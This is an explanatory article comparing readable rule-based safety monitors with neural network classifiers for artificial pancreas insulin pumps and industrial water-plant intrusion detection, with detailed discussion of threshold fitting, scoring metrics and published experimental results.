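# Simple rule-based safety monitors versus neural network classifiers in medical and industrial control

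## What are the two kinds of safety monitor, and what is claimed for the simpler one?

A safety monitor is a component, separate from an automatic controller, that checks sensor readings and the controller's commands and raises an alarm or intervenes when a hazard is likely. A hazard is a state of the patient or plant that can lead to harm, such as too much insulin in the body or too much water in a tank. Some aircraft, nuclear reactors and heart pacemakers have safety monitors, and researchers have built experimental ones for insulin pumps and water plants. One kind of monitor is a short list of readable rules written by an engineer, containing numbers that a program fits to data. The other is a neural network trained to label each situation safe or unsafe. Researchers who favour rules say they are easier to verify, explain and update, though how far this is true depends on what each of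 those terms means.

### The control loop

In an automatic control loop, a sensor measures the patient or plant, a controller compares the reading with a target and computes a command, an actuator carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. In an artificial pancreas, a device for people with type 1 diabetes, the sensor is a continuous glucose monitor, the controller is a program, and the actuator is an insulin pump. About every five minutes, the program checks blood glucose, estimates "insulin on board" (the insulin still active in the body from earlier doses), and increases, decreases, stops or maintains the flow of insulin. Too much insulin can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue over time.

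In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues use the simpler example of a water tank in SWaT, a research testbed in Singapore that treats real water on a reduced scale. A meter measures the tank's water level, a motorised valve lets water in, a pump moves it on, and a small industrial computer opens the valve when the level is low. The tank should neither overflow nor run dry. They also mention a cyberattack on a water facility in Texas, where tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected it.

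Monitors are useful because harm in such systems usually takes a while to develop. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues wrapped a monitor around the insulin controller, with access only to the controller's inputs and outputs. In their simulations, about three hours passed on average between a controller fault and the resulting hazard. The monitor has to recognise unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard if the pump carries them out in the present situation. For example, more insulin is sensible when glucose is high and rising but dangerous when it is low and falling. Still, as Finkbeiner, Schmidt and Schwenger point out in *Simplex Architecture Meets RTLola*, checking a control decision is easier than finding it. This is the basic reason to expect that a monitor can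 be much simpler than the controller it checks.

### One decision, two monitors

A rule monitor is a set of readable if-then conditions on measured quantities. Finkbeiner and colleagues' example for an artificial pancreas has only three conditions. It raises an alarm if the controller gives insulin when glucose is too low or has been dropping steeply over the past 30 minutes. It also warns if glucose has spiked above the upper limit and the pump has delivered nothing for 10 minutes.

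The 2021 monitor has twelve rules, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on measured signals over time that a computer can check. One of them is:

G (BG < BGT ∧ BG′ < 0 ∧ IOB′ > 0 ∧ IOB > β₆ ⇒ ¬u₂)

BG is blood glucose, BGT is its target value and IOB is the insulin on board. A prime marks a rate of change, u₂ is the command "increase insulin", and G means that the condition must hold at every moment of the run. Under this rule, the controller must never increase insulin when glucose is below target and falling, and insulin on board is rising and already above β₆. The form of the rule comes from medical knowledge and a hazard analysis. β₆ is a learned threshold, meaning that a program fits it to data, in this case separately for each patient. An expert could also set such thresholds by hand. A later version of the rules, in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge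 Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022), fixes the limit for stopping insulin at 70 mg/dl and omits the thresholds on insulin on board.

An even simpler method can set the tank's thresholds. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, record the lowest and highest value of each sensor in normal operation and add half of that range on either side. If the level normally moves between 500 and 800 millimetres, the monitor alarms below 350 and above 950, and nobody has to choose these thresholds by hand. But because they are based on normal operation, they may not match the levels at which harm begins. If this tank had a rim at 900 millimetres, it would overflow without an alarm.

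A neural classifier replaces the list of conditions with a trained function. It takes the readings and the command and estimates the probability that a hazard will follow within some period. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with examples that people or a scoring formula have labelled safe or unsafe. One network that Zhou and colleagues compared with their rules had two main layers of 256 and 128 units, and the connections between those layers alone have 256 × 128 = 32,768 weights.

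Suppose a patient's glucose is 95 mg/dl, below the target of 110, and falling. Insulin on board is 3 units, above this patient's threshold β₆ of 2 units, and rising. If the controller commands an increase in insulin, all four conditions of the rule hold, so the rule monitor blocks the command and can report which rule fired and which hazard it concerns. The neural classifier takes in the same glucose, insulin and command values, returns, say, 0.96 for "unsafe", and also raises an alarm. Both decisions are right, but a reader can tell from the rule alone that it would not have fired with 1.9 units on board, whereas someone would have to run the network again to find its output for that case.

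Neural monitors in industrial plants often work slightly differently. Wolsing and colleagues reviewed 70 published methods for detecting attacks on three testbeds and found that 44 used neural networks. These typically learn to predict the plant's next state and raise an alarm when the actual state is too far from the prediction. Such a network learns only from normal operation, so it needs no labelled accidents. It detects unusual behaviour, which may or may not be hazardous. Its input can be large. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks and PCA* (2019) lists 51 sensor and actuator values for every SWaT record.

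### False alarms, misses and the F1 score

A monitor has two error rates: the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it raises an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of hazardous cases in which it does not. The table gives invented results for four monitors on the same 1,000 cases, 100 hazardous and 900 safe.

| Monitor | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | F1 score |
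|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 94.5% | 0.77 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 9 | 20% | 1% | 97.1% | 0.85 |
| Always alarms | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Never alarms | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is a poor guide when hazards are rare. If 10% of cases are hazards, a monitor that never alarms is 90% accurate. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of hazards that the monitor catches. It equals twice the number of hazards caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed hazards. For monitor A, this is 180 / (180 + 45 + 10), or about 0.77.

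Monitor B has the higher F1 score but misses twice as many hazards as monitor A. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the F1 score doesn't measure. If a miss can lead to a seizure and a false alarm only causes a beep, most people would choose A. The choice is harder if every alarm makes the pump change the dose automatically, because a needless correction can itself create a hazard.

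A monitor's F1 score also depends on how its alarms are counted. Zhou and colleagues tested a decision tree, a learned chain of yes-or-no questions, as a comparison monitor. On one of two patient simulators, it raised false alarms in 99.7% of the runs that contained no hazard. Its F1 was 0.62 when scored moment by moment, with credit for an alarm shortly before a hazard, but 0.41 when scored over longer stretches of each run. An alarm that never stopped would get about the second score, given the share of hazardous stretches that the published accuracy implies. F1 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the scoring was the same. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes tests at Aachen of ways to prepare plant readings for anomaly detection. The most accurate method did not have the highest recall, and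 a plant operator usually has no way to know which measure a vendor had in mind.

With those cautions, the scores show that readable rules don't always perform well. On one simulator, the 2022 rules, without thresholds on insulin on board, scored an F1 of 0.73, while two plain neural classifiers scored 0.89 and 0.93. On the other simulator, the rules scored 0.56 and the networks 0.71 and 0.95.

### Verification and validation

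Much of the dispute about simple monitors depends on the difference between verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that the specification is right for the real patient or plant. Team-NB, the association of the European bodies that assess medical devices, describes verification as checking whether the device has been made correctly and validation as checking whether it does what it is meant to do.

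A monitor can meet its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. But the aircraft was stalling, and the roll was real. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the flight displays while the pilots were fighting to recover. The rule was very easy to read, since it only compared the roll rate with one number, but that did not prevent the failure.

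The opposite error has also occurred, again because of faulty requirements. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its output unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

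Verification and validation are easy to separate for a rule monitor. The twelve rules are the specification, and an engineer can verify that the software carries them out. Checking the software cannot settle the validation questions of whether β₆ is the right number for this patient and whether twelve rules cover every dangerous situation. A neural classifier usually has no written specification beyond its training examples. Someone can write one and check the network against it, but that requires writing down something like the rules.

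Even a simple rule depends on correct inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which restates the case for readable monitors, proposes defining them over meaningful states of the system instead of the internal activity of a neural network, and adds that they are valid only if those states are represented correctly. For example, no sensor measures insulin on board, so the software estimates it from past doses, and a wrong estimate could make even a perfectly verified rule give the wrong result.

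### The claim, and why it concerns the monitor

In their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues call neural classifiers black boxes that do not by default explain their decisions and that small disturbances in the input can mislead. They write that their own monitor uses a transparent model "which is simpler to verify, update, and protect". They also assume that the monitor will be easier to verify and make tamper-proof than the controller because its logic is far simpler. Their experiments measured accuracy, warning time, hazard prevention and computing time, but did not test whether either kind of monitor is easier to verify, update or protect. The argument is still widely shared. Wolsing and colleagues make a similar one about industrial plants, where they find that operators cannot trace most neural alarms to a cause and that a retrained model is difficult to verify if people cannot understand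 it.

The sentence contains several claims, and some may be true while others are false. "Verify" covers both mathematical proof that a monitor always alarms when it should and testing, which samples its behaviour. "Protect" can mean shielding the software from tampering or resisting small deliberate changes to the inputs, and that resistance is mostly checked by testing. "Transparent" suggests that a nurse or plant operator can understand an alarm, which only experiments with people can establish. "Update" refers to the work of changing and rechecking a monitor when the patient or plant changes.

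All this matters more for the monitor than for the controller because the safety argument depends on the monitor. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the purpose of this arrangement, which is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, is to limit the parts of the system that need to be highly trusted. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same thinking to AI and favour simple guards around opaque components.

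Littlewood and Rushby put the argument in mathematical form. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup. The failure rates of two such systems generally can't be multiplied to find how often both will fail, because a demand that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands can therefore fail together more often than once in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that their failures are not independent.

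The multiplication does work for a different quantity. Let f be the rate at which the controller behaves unsafely, and p the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault at all that could make it miss a violation. An undetected failure requires an unsafe controller and an imperfect monitor. Knowing that the monitor has a fault somewhere does not make the controller any more likely to fail in the next hour, so

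rate of undetected failures ≤ f × p

If the controller behaves unsafely once in 10,000 hours (f) and engineers can justify a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monitor is imperfect (p), undetected failures occur at most once in 10 million hours. Engineers can justify such a low p only for a very simple component. A classifier known to miss some violations is certainly imperfect, so p is 1 and the bound is just f, the controller's own failure rate. The classifier may still prevent many accidents, but this bound does not take that into account.

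The same reasoning limits what rules can gain. The 2021 rule monitor also missed about 2% of hazardous samples on one simulator. It can be perfect only at checking the conditions in its rules. How well those conditions match real hazards varies from case to case, and Littlewood and Rushby treat that match as a question of reliability, not perfection. They also add a separate term for anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. Zhou and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are sound or that other methods protect them. False alarms need a separate argument because the monitor alone causes them. Where a false alarm is harmful, as on Flight 903, the acceptable doubt about the monitor can be far lower than one in a thousand.

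### How simple is simple?

The term "transparent" covers very different monitors. A set of twelve rules fits on a page. A decision tree is readable in principle, but a large one has too many branches for anyone to follow, and the tree in the 2021 study gave constant false alarms despite its readable form. A program that extracts rules from plant data may return thousands of them, each clear on its own but too many to understand as a whole. In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing and colleagues instead use equations learned from data. Their equation for the tank predicts the next level as the present level plus 0.192 times the inflow, minus 0.197 times the outflow, plus a small correction. An engineer can see at once that this is physically sensible.

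Neural networks vary at least as much. The classifiers in the insulin studies have a few hundred units, while large language models have billions of weights. Nobody can read either kind like a rule, but a network with tens of thousands of weights and a handful of inputs gives engineers far less to analyse. The opacity of the largest models is therefore not enough to determine what engineers can establish about a small one.

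## How are a rule monitor's thresholds learned, and how well did it work in an artificial pancreas?

The most detailed experiments in favour of rule monitors concern the artificial pancreas. To build the twelve-rule monitor in their 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues analysed the hazards, listed the commands that could cause them, and wrote a rule for each dangerous combination, leaving the threshold blank. They then simulated thousands of runs in which the controller went wrong and used a program to set the thresholds from those runs. The finished rules predicted hazards more accurately than any neural network in the comparison. *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes the method more fully, repeats the comparison and adds data from a clinical trial.

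### From accidents to rules

The hazard analysis starts with the accidents the pump must avoid, which are the complications of low or high blood glucose, and works back to their causes. This gives two hazards, too much insulin (H1) and too little (H2).

Next, the analysts choose four quantities to describe the patient's situation: glucose, insulin on board, and the rate of change of each. At this stage they need only ranges, such as "above target" or "falling", and the exact numbers come later. The controller can decrease insulin (u₁), increase it (u₂), stop it (u₃) or keep the present rate (u₄). If glucose is above or below target, and glucose and insulin on board can each be rising, steady or falling, there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations of situation and command. A program can list them all, and experts or a simulator can pick out those that might end in H1 or H2. This produces a table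 of twelve rules, some of which cover several combinations. Some combinations, such as decreasing insulin while glucose is high but steady, have no rule.

Four of the twelve rules, in the same notation as before, show the pattern.

| Rule | Situation | Unsafe command | Hazard | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BG > BGT, BG′ > 0, IOB′ < 0, IOB < β₁ | u₁ | H2 | Don't cut insulin when glucose is high and rising and the little insulin on board is wearing off. |
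| 9 | BG > BGT, IOB < β₉ | u₃ | H2 | Don't stop insulin when glucose is high and little insulin is on board. |
| 10 | BG < β₁₂ | anything but u₃ | H1 | Stop insulin when glucose is very low. |
| 12 | BG < BGT, BG′ < 0, IOB′ ≥ 0, IOB > β₁₁ | u₄ | H1 | Don't carry on as before when glucose is low and falling and plenty of insulin is on board and not wearing off. |

Without its time limits, rule 12 in the 2023 version is:

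G (BG < BGT ∧ BG′ < 0 ∧ IOB′ ≥ 0 ∧ IOB > β₁₁ ∧ u₄ ⇒ F H1)

F means "at some point within a set time", so the rule is a prediction that a patient in this situation who gets this command will end up with too much insulin. The 2021 version ends its rules with a prohibition instead, in this case "not u₄". A computer can verify at every step whether the controller respects the prohibition, but validating the prediction requires data from patients.

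One of the two controllers in the study, an open-source insulin pump program called OpenAPS, already had a safeguard similar to rule 10. According to its reference design, OpenAPS withholds insulin when glucose is below a set threshold and is falling or not rising fast enough. It also returns to the patient's pre-programmed rate when information is missing or contradictory. Rule 10 is stricter because it requires insulin to be stopped even if glucose is already recovering. More importantly, the monitor applies rule 10 from outside the controller. An error that makes the controller treat low glucose as high also disables the controller's own safeguard, but the monitor's still works as long as the monitor gets the true reading.

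### Producing runs that go wrong

A program needs examples of malfunctioning pumps to learn where danger begins, but researchers can't overdose patients to collect them. Zhou and colleagues used fault injection, deliberately putting errors into a controller to see what follows. They connected working controller software to simulated patients. OpenAPS ran with ten patients in Glucosym, a simulator with models of real people with type 1 diabetes. Basal-Bolus ran with ten patients in the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing an artificial pancreas before clinical trials.

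Each run simulates a patient sleeping after dinner until the next day. It lasts 12.5 hours, or 150 five-minute steps, and starts with glucose between 80 and 200 mg/dl. At a random moment, an error enters the controller's variables and stays for a while. It may set an output to zero, freeze a reading, push a value to its permitted maximum or minimum, or add or subtract some amount. These errors correspond to faults behind real recalls of insulin pumps. There are 882 runs per patient, which makes 8,820 on each simulator and about 2.6 million steps in all.

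Hazards occurred in 33.9% of runs on Glucosym and 39.3% on UVA-Padova. Nearly all of those on Glucosym were cases of too much insulin, while the two types of hazard were almost equally common on UVA-Padova. The same kinds of error led to a hazard in 6.7% of one patient's runs and 92.4% of another's. In 7.1% of the hazardous OpenAPS runs, the hazard came before the injected error, so the controller had reached a hazardous state without it.

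A formula decided which runs counted as hazardous. It turns each glucose reading into a risk score:

risk(BG) = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The risk score is zero at about 112.5 mg/dl and rises in both directions, to about 8 at 70 and 180 mg/dl and about 22 at 50 and 250. Zhou and colleagues labelled a stretch of about an hour hazardous if the risk was still increasing and the average risk was above 5 from low readings or above 9 from high readings. Steady readings of about 77 or 187 mg/dl would reach those limits. Neither level is an emergency, so the F1 scores in these studies measure how well a monitor predicts raised risk rather than seizures.

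### Fitting the thresholds

In rule 6, the earlier example, β₆ limits the insulin on board at which the controller may still increase the flow. Suppose the controller increased it in three runs that ended in H1, with 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0 units on board. A threshold of 1 unit would catch all three runs but would also raise alarms in many harmless situations. A threshold of 3 units would miss the first run. The best choice is just below 2.5 units, the highest threshold that still catches all three.

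The program needs a score that expresses this preference. The standard measure of how well a signal satisfies a temporal logic formula is r, the distance of a run from the threshold, in this case insulin on board minus β₆. The rule catches the run if r is positive and misses it if r is negative. But a program that maximises r finds useless thresholds. *TeLEx*, by Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, illustrates this with a car that slows from 14 to 8 in the six seconds after it starts to turn. The program should find the speed α that the car gets down to, which is 8. Since r is only 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000, the program would instead choose 1,000 or more, a bound that is true but uninformative.

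Minimising the absolute value of r doesn't quite work either. A threshold of 7.99 scores almost as well as 8, even though the car never got that slow in the six seconds. The curve also has a sharp corner exactly where the program should settle, which is awkward for optimisation methods that follow a slope downhill.

Zhou and colleagues therefore use a smooth loss function, a penalty that the program tries to make as small as possible:

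loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

| r | e^(−r) | r | 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20.09 | −3 | 0.00 | 17.08 |
| −1 | 2.72 | −1 | 0.12 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

The exponential term penalizes misses steeply, while the r term penalizes loose thresholds more gently. Missing a run by 3 units gives a loss of 17.08, compared with 2.05 for a threshold that is 3 units too loose. The sum of these two terms is smallest at r = 0, exactly on the boundary. Subtracting the last term moves the minimum to about r = 0.5, which puts the threshold slightly on the safe side of the data. Half a unit is a meaningful margin for insulin on board, but for glucose it is only half a milligram per decilitre, which is negligible unless someone rescales the data first.

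When there are several runs, the program averages their losses, and minimizing the average alone can produce a threshold that misses an unusual run. For the three runs above, the average is smallest at about β₆ = 2.6, which would miss the run with 2.5 units on board. The method prevents this by also requiring r to be positive for every hazardous run the rule is meant to cover, which lowers the threshold to just under 2.5. This requirement makes the threshold sensitive to outliers. A single hazardous run with 0.5 units on board would lower β₆ to 0.5 or less and increase false alarms. Safe runs can't raise it again, because the published formula adds up the loss over hazardous runs only.

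The loss builds on the one in TeLEx, which Jha and colleagues designed for programs that have examples of only one kind. In a preliminary test on 50 runs of one simulated patient, Zhou and colleagues found thresholds in 0.02 seconds with their loss, and the resulting monitor had an F1 score of 0.94. With TeLEx, finding thresholds took 21.79 seconds and the monitor's F1 score was 0.60. In the 2023 version, the last denominator contains r instead of 1, as in TeLEx. This moves the minimum for a single run from r = 0.5 to about r = 0.27, which makes little difference in practice.

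In both methods, a person supplies the form of the rule and the program finds the numbers. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues use a program to learn concise signal temporal logic formulas that can predict violations of safety conditions, including conditions on quantities the monitor can't observe directly.

### How accurately the monitors predicted hazards

In the 2021 study, the rule monitor had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.98 on the two simulators. The best neural network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), scored 0.88 and 0.94. An LSTM processes a series of readings in order and carries information from one to the next.

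The 2023 comparison also includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without memory, and two monitors that use neither the twelve rules nor a neural network. One of these follows general medical guidelines and raises an alarm if glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dl, changes sharply, or stays unusually high or low for too long. The other predicts the next glucose value with a single equation for the patient's metabolism and raises an alarm if the prediction is out of range. The table converts false alarm rates into false alarms per day, based on one check every five minutes (288 a day) and the assumption that nearly all of those checks are safe.

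| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | Miss rate | False alarms a day | F1, UVA-Padova | Miss rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.72 | 32% | 6 | 0.75 | under 1% | 20 |
| Glucose equation | 0.71 | 34% | 6 | 0.96 | 2% | under 3 |
| Twelve rules, thresholds not fitted | 0.81 | 30% | 3 | 0.89 | 4% | 6 |
| Twelve rules, fitted thresholds | 0.96 | 2% | 3 | 0.97 | 3% | under 3 |
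| MLP | 0.89 | 7% | 6 | 0.71 | 56% | under 3 |
| LSTM | 0.81 | 6% | 12 | 0.95 | 6% | under 3 |

The fitted rules have the best F1 on both simulators. On Glucosym they clearly beat both networks, but on UVA-Padova they lead the LSTM by only 0.02 and the glucose equation by only 0.01.

Three false alarms a day may be too many, because the simulated patients are asleep and one or two alarms would occur in each 12.5-hour run. The published rates are rounded, so "1%" can mean anything from about 1.4 to 4.3 alarms a day. However, false alarms often come in a row, and several consecutive ones would probably feel like a single alarm. Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate LSTM to estimate how much time remained before a hazard, and discarded alarms for which the estimate was very long. This reduced the rules' false alarm rate by 62% on Glucosym and 44% on UVA-Padova. They don't report how many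 correct alarms the filter discarded, but it may well have discarded some, since its estimates were wrong by 45 minutes on average.

The fitted rules warned about 100 minutes before the hazard on average. The networks also warned early, but their warning times varied more from run to run. The two monitors that used neither the twelve rules nor a neural network had the worst timing.

Checking the rules took 15.8 microseconds on a desktop computer, about a thousand times faster than running the MLP (15.9 milliseconds) or the LSTM (18.1 milliseconds). All three are fast enough for a decision every five minutes, though the difference could matter for the battery and processor of a real pump. Much of the networks' time was probably overhead from their software library, since a modern processor can do the tens of thousands of multiplications in such a small network within microseconds. Even the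 guideline monitor, which involves hardly any arithmetic, took 3.1 milliseconds.

Every alarm from the rules also comes with a hazard type, H1 or H2, while the networks in the 2023 comparison only labelled a command safe or unsafe. An engineer could train a network to name the hazard too, but the rules' hazard types come from the hazard analysis and need no further training.

### From prediction to prevention

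In 2021 Zhou and colleagues also let the monitors correct the pump's commands after an alarm. The rules prevented 54% of the hazards this way, and a neural network smaller than the LSTM prevented 39%. The corrections also caused new hazards in runs that would otherwise have been safe, 8 with the rules and 177 with the network.

The second comparison is more striking because these patients would have been fine without the monitor. The 2023 version avoids this problem by assuming the monitor only warns the patient, who then checks the command and suspends it if necessary. That removes the direct danger, but the patient has to wake up and make the right decision.

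The monitor caught about 98% of the hazardous moments but prevented only 54% of hazards. An insulin pump can stop giving insulin, but it can't remove what is already in the body, and a dose's effect peaks 60 to 90 minutes after it enters. An average warning of 100 minutes therefore leaves little time to prevent a hazard, and later warnings leave less.

### One patient or many

The high scores depend on fitting the thresholds to each patient. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one set of thresholds to 70% of the simulated patients and tested it on the rest, the F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.96 for individual thresholds. The false alarm rate rose from 1% to 8%, or from about 3 alarms a day to 23, and the miss rate rose from almost zero to 8%. This drop in performance is plausible given how differently the patients reacted to the same errors.

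The MLP scored an F1 of 0.89 on Glucosym after training on each patient's own data, so the rules no longer outperform it when they use shared thresholds. A network trained on other patients' data would probably also do worse, but none was tested.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted thresholds to runs without injected errors, which are closer to the data a real pump collects. The false alarm rate stayed at 1%, but the monitor missed 27% of the hazards, and its F1 fell to 0.83. The rules work best when their thresholds are fitted to many dangerous runs from the same patient, which a doctor can't arrange for a new patient. The researchers suggest estimating a patient's characteristics from data or a physical examination and then simulating the dangerous runs. The thresholds would then be only as good as the simulation. Until someone tries this with real patients, F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.83 are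 more realistic guides than 0.96 to how well the monitor would perform at first.

### What explains the result

Readability alone doesn't explain the rules' success. The decision tree in the 2021 comparison was also readable, but it did much worse than the networks on one simulator. The medical guidelines are even easier to read than the twelve rules, yet they scored only 0.72 and 0.75.

The 2023 results also show that the rules needed both the experts' knowledge and the patient's data. Going from the guidelines to the twelve rules without fitted thresholds raised the F1 score by 0.09 on Glucosym and 0.14 on UVA-Padova, which is roughly what the experts' list of dangerous situations contributed. Fitting the thresholds to the patient's data added another 0.15 and 0.08, respectively. Without this fitting, the rules would have scored lower than the MLP on Glucosym and the LSTM on UVA-Padova.

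To give the two neural networks the same knowledge, Zhou and colleagues trained further versions with an extra penalty whenever the output disagreed with the unfitted rules. On UVA-Padova, the MLP's F1 score rose from 0.71 to 0.82, while the LSTM's fell from 0.95 to 0.90. On Glucosym, both improved slightly. When the researchers scored longer stretches of each run instead of single moments, the LSTM with the extra penalty was 0.01 ahead of the fitted rules on both simulators. In his 2024 dissertation, *Context-Aware Assurance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou extends this idea by building safety rules into learned models.

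The advantage of rules also depends on the task. The 2023 study includes six similar rules for OpenPilot, a driver assistance program that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. When scored moment by moment, the LSTM reached an F1 of 0.99 and missed under 1% of hazardous cases, while the fitted rules reached 0.97 and missed 5%.

There is some evidence that the twelve rules cover the dangerous situations in the simulators reasonably well. In another experiment, a simulated attacker who knew every rule and threshold tampered with the controller only while none of the rules' conditions held. None of these attacks caused a hazard, but they used only three ways of choosing the false values, so a cleverer attacker might still find a gap in the rules.

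Some features of the comparison favour the rules. Zhou and colleagues built and tuned the competing networks themselves, and the results depend a lot on such choices. On Glucosym, an LSTM scored 0.88 in the 2021 study, 0.93 in the group's 2022 study of robustness and 0.81 in 2023. In each of the three Glucosym comparisons that the rules won, their lead over the best network was smaller than the 0.12 between the highest and lowest of these scores. The networks' alarm level may also have been poorly chosen. On UVA-Padova, the MLP missed 56% of hazards but had a false alarm rate under 1%. Such a network outputs a probability, so an engineer could lower the level at which it raises an alarm, which would catch more hazards but cause more false alarms. The study reports each network at only one level.

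Other features made the task easier for every monitor. The same kinds of error occurred in the training and test runs. Nobody ate or exercised, although both can change glucose quickly, independently of the controller. The monitor's glucose readings were also assumed to be correct.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the rules on glucose and insulin records from a six-month clinical trial of a commercial artificial pancreas, with 168 participants aged 14 to 71. They took 150 readings from each day, again split each patient's data into training and test parts, and labelled hazards with the same risk formula. The fitted rules had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 on the simulators. Networks trained with the extra penalty scored 0.85. The researchers also report that their monitors predicted 99.5% of the serious episodes in the records, such as glucose below 54 mg/dl for at least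 15 minutes, but they don't give the false alarm rate. They report no score for an ordinary neural network on these records, so the evidence that the rules clearly outperform such networks comes only from simulated patients.

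## Do simple thresholds detect as much as neural networks in industrial plants and operating rooms?

Industrial plants and operating rooms provide a wider test than the insulin studies, which used simulated patients. On recorded attacks against a water testbed, four very simple detectors detected slightly more than the average published method but less than the best neural networks. In surgery, a simple blood pressure threshold predicts dangerous drops almost as well as a commercial learned index. That index is a logistic regression, so the surgical evidence is about learned predictors in general, not neural networks.

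### Four detectors that only learn ranges

In 2022, Wolsing and colleagues built detectors to test how simple a detector could be and still work. Each monitors a single sensor or actuator. It learns the lowest and highest values of one property during normal operation and raises an alarm when that property leaves the range.

| Detector | Property | Example of what it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax | The value itself | A tank level far above normal |
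| Gradient | The change from one reading to the next | A level that jumps within a second |
| Steadytime | How long the value stays the same | A valve that an attacker holds open |
| Histogram | How often each value occurs in a fixed period | A pump that switches on and off too often |

Steadytime and Histogram work only for signals with at most ten different values, such as valve positions, because a noisy level reading rarely repeats exactly.

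As in the earlier tank example, the detectors widen every learned range by half its width on either side. If the tank level normally changes by between −0.5 and +0.5 millimetres a second, Gradient raises an alarm below −1 and above +1. If a valve normally stays open for 10 to 30 minutes, Steadytime raises an alarm after 40 minutes. The lower limit here is zero, so an attacker could open and close the valve as quickly as they liked without setting off this detector. Wolsing and colleagues added the margin because sensors are noisy and no recording covers everything that can normally happen. They used the same margin for all signals and plants.

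Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, later tried 10,000 margins for MinMax, from zero to five times the standard one. On the SWaT water testbed, the F1 score fell sharply when the margin was less than about 0.6 of the standard, but larger margins hardly changed it, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of margin. The small effect of larger margins also suggests that the attacks are crude. At five times the standard margin, the permitted range is six times as wide as the range in normal operation. The attacks that count most towards the score must therefore push some signal extremely far outside its normal range, or move one that never moved in normal operation.

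### Results on the water testbed and elsewhere

The SWaT test recording contains 36 attacks in about five days. MinMax caught 23 of them, Gradient 25, Steadytime 14 and Histogram 13, and together they caught 27. Among publications that used SWaT, Wolsing and colleagues found twelve complex methods with a list of the attacks each had caught. These methods caught 25 attacks on average, with a range of 13 to 32.

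Three of the twelve methods aren't neural networks. The nine that are caught 26.3 attacks on average, slightly fewer than the simple detectors' 27. Four of the nine caught between 29 and 32, up to five more than the simple detectors, but a network picked at random would more likely than not have caught fewer.

Other researchers have repeatedly reported four of the nine attacks that the simple detectors missed as undetectable. Together, the twelve complex methods caught all but one of the 36 attacks, but seven of them missed at least one attack that all four simple detectors caught.

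The four detectors together raised 23 false alarms, or between four and five a day. Wolsing and colleagues also ran a neural network that predicts the plant's next readings from recent ones. It caught 26 attacks and raised 37 false alarms.

The gap in F1 scores is far larger, at 0.78 for the simple detectors and 0.17 for the network, but much of it comes from how F1 is calculated. Gradient, for example, caught 25 attacks but had an F1 of 0.01. If an attacker raises a level reading by 300 millimetres, holds it there for 20 minutes and then lets it drop back, Gradient raises an alarm for one second at the start and another at the end. F1 is scored moment by moment here, so nearly all of the 1,200 seconds in between count as misses, even though an operator would have had the alarm in the first second. The network's alarms were also brief, covering only 11% of the time under attack.

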